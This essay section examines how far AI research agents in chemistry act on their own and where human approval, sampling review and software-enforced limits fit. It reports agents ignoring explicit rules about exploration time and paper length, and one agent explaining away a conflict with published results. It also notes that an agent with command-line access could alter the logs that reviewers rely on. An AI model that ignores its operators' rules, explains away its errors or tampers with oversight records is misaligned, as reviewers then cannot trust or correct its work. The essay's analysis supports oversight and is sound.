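Wang and colleagues rate DREAMS "L2+", approaching L3. The L2+ seems fair, since the agents planned their own tests, repaired failed runs and changed the plan when a report failed. "Approaching L3" is more generous, because the request in the platinum study already named the surface, the molecule, its coverage and the two sites to compare. The agents ran all eight calculations in the final round, so they never had to decide which candidate to try next, which is the main decision in a search. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that establishing full L3 would require problems without known solutions.

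People had also built decisions into the tools. The library that generates the surfaces uses symmetry to give the agents four distinct binding sites on this platinum surface. Without using symmetry, they would have had 121 sites to test on a grid of positions 0.1 Å apart. The library saves a lot of computation, but the agents can't consider a site that it leaves out.

In the first version of the study, the prompt gave the agents an expected answer, that published PBE calculations favour the hollow site by 0.24 eV, and asked them to explain any disagreement and try to improve their accuracy. The revised prompt omits this, which makes the test of autonomy much fairer.

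A single autonomy level also doesn't show how autonomy differs between stages. MASTER's agents choose the next metal from the results so far, so they have more autonomy in the search than DREAMS does. But in MASTER's benchmark the energies came from a table, so the agents had no failed DFT runs to repair. Of the three systems, only SciAgents proposes research questions, but it leaves all the testing to people. Whether it ranks above or below DREAMS depends on which stage one counts. A list of who decides at each stage would be only slightly longer than a single level and more useful.

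### What an approval costs

A person can step in when an agent proposes a question, picks a method, submits a job that needs a lot of computing time, gets an anomalous result or is about to publish a claim. Stopping for a person at any of these points adds waiting time, because agents keep working at night, when most people are off.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and answers every request immediately during those hours. A request that arrives in a gap of g hours between working days waits g/2 hours on average, and the chance of arriving in that gap is g/168. Adding up the gaps gives

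average wait = Σ g² / (2 × 168)

If a person gives approvals only during eight-hour workdays, Monday to Friday, each week has four gaps of 16 hours and one of 64. A request made at a random time then waits about 15 hours on average, and ten such requests would add more than six days to a study. The delay is smaller if the agent can do other work while it waits.

Approving the research question takes little effort because it happens once, before work starts. It is also the only check that catches a careful study of something that doesn't matter. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid electrolytes, the materials that carry ions through a solid-state battery. A generator such as MatterGen can optimise whichever property the user specifies, but someone has to decide whether conductivity, stability against the electrodes or ease of manufacture is the real obstacle.

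Leaving the choice of question to people doesn't guarantee good questions. Bisht and colleagues worry that AI tools draw researchers towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption shrank the range of topics by 4.6 percent. Some of the difference in output may arise because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. Scientists already share the choice of question with AI to some extent. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. These academics often asked the model what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but when they had a specific question to develop, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

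Reviewing the method can catch a mistake before it affects every later step. In one study, El Agente Quntur compared two functionals for predicting the magnetic resonance of a phosphorus compound. It optimised the molecule's shape with only one of them and used that shape for both. A chemist could have spotted this by reading the plan for a minute or two.

Approving a job before it runs makes sense if

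p × C > r

where p is the share of jobs that the reviewer would rightly stop, C the cost of a job, and r the cost of a review. If a review takes 15 minutes of a researcher's time at $60 an hour, and one job in twenty is faulty, approval pays only for jobs that cost more than $300. The DFT runs in AutoDFT's benchmark cost $29 to $88 per task, so a person shouldn't approve each one. A two-hour run on 256 nodes of a supercomputer is probably well above the limit. The formula leaves out the damage from a wrong result that somebody later relies on, which can justify reviewing even a cheap calculation. When thousands of similar jobs are waiting, reading the first input file before submitting the rest is an obvious compromise.

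### Optional human input in El Agente Quntur

Quntur can work alone or ask a person about important choices. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues used both modes on several research problems, and the results show what human input did and didn't achieve.

In a study of how an isocyanide molecule rearranges, Quntur first proposed a pathway that its own calculations showed to be unfeasible. It then suggested another, through an excited form of the molecule, and explored it after a person confirmed the choice. This pathway turned out to need too much energy. Quntur also did not detect that two of the structures it was comparing were the same. The person who approved the pathway caught neither problem, and may have had no way to foresee them.

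Human input was more useful in a study of acetylacetone, a molecule that switches between two forms in water. The users had specified two models of the surrounding water, and both gave the wrong balance between the forms. Quntur recommended a third model only after the users asked it to compare its results with earlier computational studies. This model matched experiment to within 1 kcal/mol, but a model chosen because it matches a known measurement may not do as well on the next molecule.

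In one of the two studies for which people had to supply the molecular structures, Quntur examined how the groups attached to a platinum atom affect its reactions. The calculated trend clearly differed from the published one, and Quntur attributed this to differences in method. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues disagree, because different methods should still give the same trend. They think most of the transition-state results are wrong.

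Yet Quntur did the same thing successfully when it worked alone on DMABN, a molecule that can emit light from two different excited states. Its results contradicted the molecule's known behaviour. After a literature search, it correctly explained that it had simulated a gas, while the known behaviour occurs in solution. In both cases the agent explained away a conflict with the literature. Only someone who knows chemistry can tell the good explanation from the bad one, so an anomalous result is one of the best reasons to interrupt a person.

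In these few cases, which the developers selected, people helped most when they supplied something the agent lacked, such as a structure or a pointed question, and least when they only approved a proposal.

People can be wrong about anomalies too. Bisht and colleagues recall that Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry in 1982, when crystallographers considered such a pattern impossible. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after making it. People who review an agent's anomalies should therefore be able to order another calculation, not just accept or reject the result.

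DREAMS currently gives people fewer chances to intervene. The user can read the agents' canvas, but Wang and colleagues haven't yet activated the option to write on it. The software saves the study's state, so it can resume or rewind a run.

### More results than people can check

Review just before publication is the last chance to catch an error privately. The reviewer can see the whole study, and one approval per study causes little delay. But the amount of material makes review difficult. The platinum study's record has hundreds of tool calls, and in one guarded run the software called its language-model judges 1,444 times. Checking those assessments at one minute each would take a person about 24 hours.

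Reading a random sample doesn't help much. If a reviewer checks a fraction f of the record and d entries are faulty, the chance of finding at least one of them is roughly

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵈ

Checking a tenth of the record has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault if there is only one, and a 41 percent chance of finding at least one if there are five. It is better to read the entries where something unusual happened, such as when the supervisor overrode a warning about fixed slab layers. The supervisor's recorded reason was that the runs differed only in settings that help a calculation converge, while the cutoff, k-point spacing and smearing were identical. An expert could check that claim in a few minutes.

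The same shortage affects science more widely. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with one of the study's leaders. The researchers also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI tools, led the study. A growing backlog also isn't necessarily bad if the best ideas still get tested. But the result fits what happened with crystal structures, where researchers predicted far more than they synthesized.

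Nobody knows how much AI output goes unchecked. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example to ask for a clarification or correction, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The scientists may have checked some of the other answers outside the chat, which a study of chat messages can't detect.

Publishing has run into the same limit. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, mostly before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions took about eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five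 papers.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap that will give arXiv time to improve its moderation. It didn't reduce total submissions, at least at first. arXiv received about 42,000 papers that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit per person affects only the most prolific submitters, so the total can keep growing as more people submit.

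Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on human capacity rather than on how much science people are doing. That is a fair description of the cap, which treats a careful group with three good papers the same as someone posting three poor ones. The objection would be stronger if there were already a reliable way to tell those papers apart without using moderators' time.

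There could also be fewer qualified reviewers. *Conjecture Machines*, Google DeepMind's 2026 essay on AI agents in science, warns that agents could leave young scientists without the judgement they need to use agents well, and suggests that graduate training may need periods of work without them. For DFT, that might mean doing some convergence tests by hand before supervising an agent that does them.

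### Limits that don't need anyone's attention

People can keep some decisions without having to watch the agents, by setting a limit once and letting ordinary software enforce it. The limit has to be in the software, not only in the prompt. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days to answer a research question and write a paper. The agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be.

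A compute budget is easy to enforce. In DREAMS, one agent estimates the resources each job needs and sends the job to the cluster's scheduler, the program that allocates processors. An administrator can cap the account's total there, whatever the agent requests. A cap limits how much an agent uses but doesn't ensure that the agent uses it well. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested each had $3,000 for language-model calls and left more than half unspent, although the papers they wrote didn't meet the agents' own standards.

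Permissions determine what an agent can damage on a shared computer. DREAMS's agents can't edit files directly and must use tools that check their input. After an agent files a report, the software removes all its tools except those for bookkeeping until the step ends, so that unchecked numbers can't enter later work. Quntur's agents have a command line and can write Python programs. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues argue that narrower tools could leave an agent unable to finish a task even when it has reasoned correctly. Both choices are reasonable, but a command line gives an agent all the powers of the account it runs under, so the agent should have its own account, with no right to change other people's files or submit jobs under their names.

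An append-only log protects against tampering by an agent that can reach it only through the approved tools. If the agent has a command line, the log needs to be stored where the agent's account can't write, or the agent could alter the evidence that a reviewer depends on.

Hazardous chemistry needs a different kind of restriction, because the danger may come from the user. A program that searches for molecules with low toxicity can search for high toxicity if someone reverses the goal. The risk is smaller for a system that builds metal surfaces than for one that designs molecules and can have them made. Developers can screen requests and results, and laboratories can require a qualified person to approve any new synthesis. Google DeepMind notes that sensitive datasets in fields such as virology often come with rules about who may use them, and calls for similar controls on agents, with a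 record of what they accessed. Safety researchers also need to study toxic compounds, so screening will sometimes block legitimate work, and someone with the right expertise has to be able to grant exceptions.

### The argument over full autonomy

In May 2026, Bisht and colleagues argued that today's agents are useful collaborators but are not built for independent discovery in the natural sciences. Their argument excludes mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds. In materials science, a DFT calculation takes hours and provides only indirect evidence of stability, and a synthesis can take months.

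They give four reasons. People still choose the problems. Models learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and much practical laboratory knowledge. Training on human preferences makes models' ideas more alike, which their hypothesis hivemind experiment was meant to illustrate. Most benchmarks test single answers, without feedback from physical experiments.

Good evidence supports the second reason. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained partly on unpublished failures chose better conditions for making new vanadium selenites than experienced chemists did. But this also suggests that laboratories could solve the problem by recording and sharing their failures. SynAgent already produces such data by deliberately testing conditions it predicts will fail.

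Bisht and colleagues' argument that better scaffolds won't be enough is a weaker part of the case, because it relies partly on the 1.5 percent figure, which comes from two very similar single-agent scaffolds. Their definition of a collaborator is also very broad. A system counts as one if people still do at least one of four things: specify the problem, operate the instruments, carry out the experiment or interpret the results, so an agent that did everything except load the furnace would still qualify.

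They don't rule out independent AI scientists. They recommend training models against scientific simulations, giving agents a lasting, revisable record of their beliefs, and choosing applications by scientific need. They also want a central registry of AI-generated hypotheses. If agents had to register each hypothesis before testing it, readers could see how many had failed before one succeeded.

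Many builders of these systems expect to give them more autonomy. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues have a ten-stage plan to turn Quntur from a collaborator into an autonomous researcher. The early stages cover public access, teaching and links to other agents. Later ones add more simulation programs and specially trained agents for molecular structure, Quntur's main weakness. In the last three, Quntur would carry out complete research projects with robotic laboratories. This is a plan rather than a result, but it addresses faults the developers have observed.

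Google DeepMind reports results from Co-Scientist, its system for generating hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance, a question his team had spent most of a decade answering. Within two days, the system returned five explanations, and the first matched the team's unpublished answer. In another project, Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist picked three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked in tests on human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did.

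The first case is impressive, though Penadés could pose the question well because he already knew the answer. The second case is too small to show that the system beats an expert. If all five drugs had been equally likely to work, both successes would have been among Co-Scientist's three picks by chance 30 percent of the time. In both cases people chose the problem and did the experiments, so both are examples of the collaboration that Bisht and colleagues support. Google DeepMind itself says that agents haven't yet made it much easier to validate ideas.

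The study by Kirgis and colleagues comes closer to testing whether agents can do research independently. They gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers on AI and had the original researchers grade the resulting papers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without help and proposed directions similar to the researchers' own. However, they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. The researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which meant rejection.

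This evidence is limited because it covers only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and newer models have come out since. However, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software ran into nearly all the same problems. AI research should also be easier for agents than materials research, because they can run the experiments themselves on a computer, while materials research involves weeks of waiting and samples that stick to their containers.

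The two camps therefore disagree more about how soon the remaining problems will be solved than about today's systems. An agent could also learn to choose good questions before people can reliably tell that it has, and a laboratory would then still have reason to approve the questions itself.

### What the Genesis Mission requires

The US government is building a national platform for AI in science called the Genesis Mission. President Trump's executive order of November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), created the programme and made the Secretary of Energy responsible for it. The platform is to combine supercomputers, federal datasets and robotic laboratories with AI agents that explore design spaces, evaluate experimental outcomes and automate workflows. Those agents would take on several of the decisions discussed above.

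The order is most detailed about access and security. The Secretary must set up strict vetting of users and collaborators, set cybersecurity standards, and ensure compliance with classification and export-control rules. These measures could also limit the misuse of chemical design, though the order doesn't mention that risk. The order also requires a policy on who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments.

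The order has much less on whether results are correct. The Secretary had 120 days to identify the platform's first data and models, with plans for tracking their provenance. Those plans would help someone trace a result back to its training data, but they don't have to include a record of what an agent did with the data. A review of robotic laboratories, due within 240 days, had to cover the technical and operational standards they need, which could include standards for checking results. Nothing in the order requires a person to verify an agent's finding before publication or establishes who is responsible if the finding is wrong.

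The Department of Energy and its laboratories may have their own rules on these points, and executive orders do not usually set scientific procedure. The US National Science Foundation has also put $100 million towards a national network of facilities for automated experiments, according to Google DeepMind.

For now, responsibility mostly rests with the people who sign a paper. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, declare that they used ChatGPT to improve the wording of parts of their manuscript, reviewed the result and take full responsibility for the content. The Genesis Mission order requires an annual report that could make such responsibility easier to check. The report must cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but it does not have to include how many of the platform's results failed when someone tried to repeat them.
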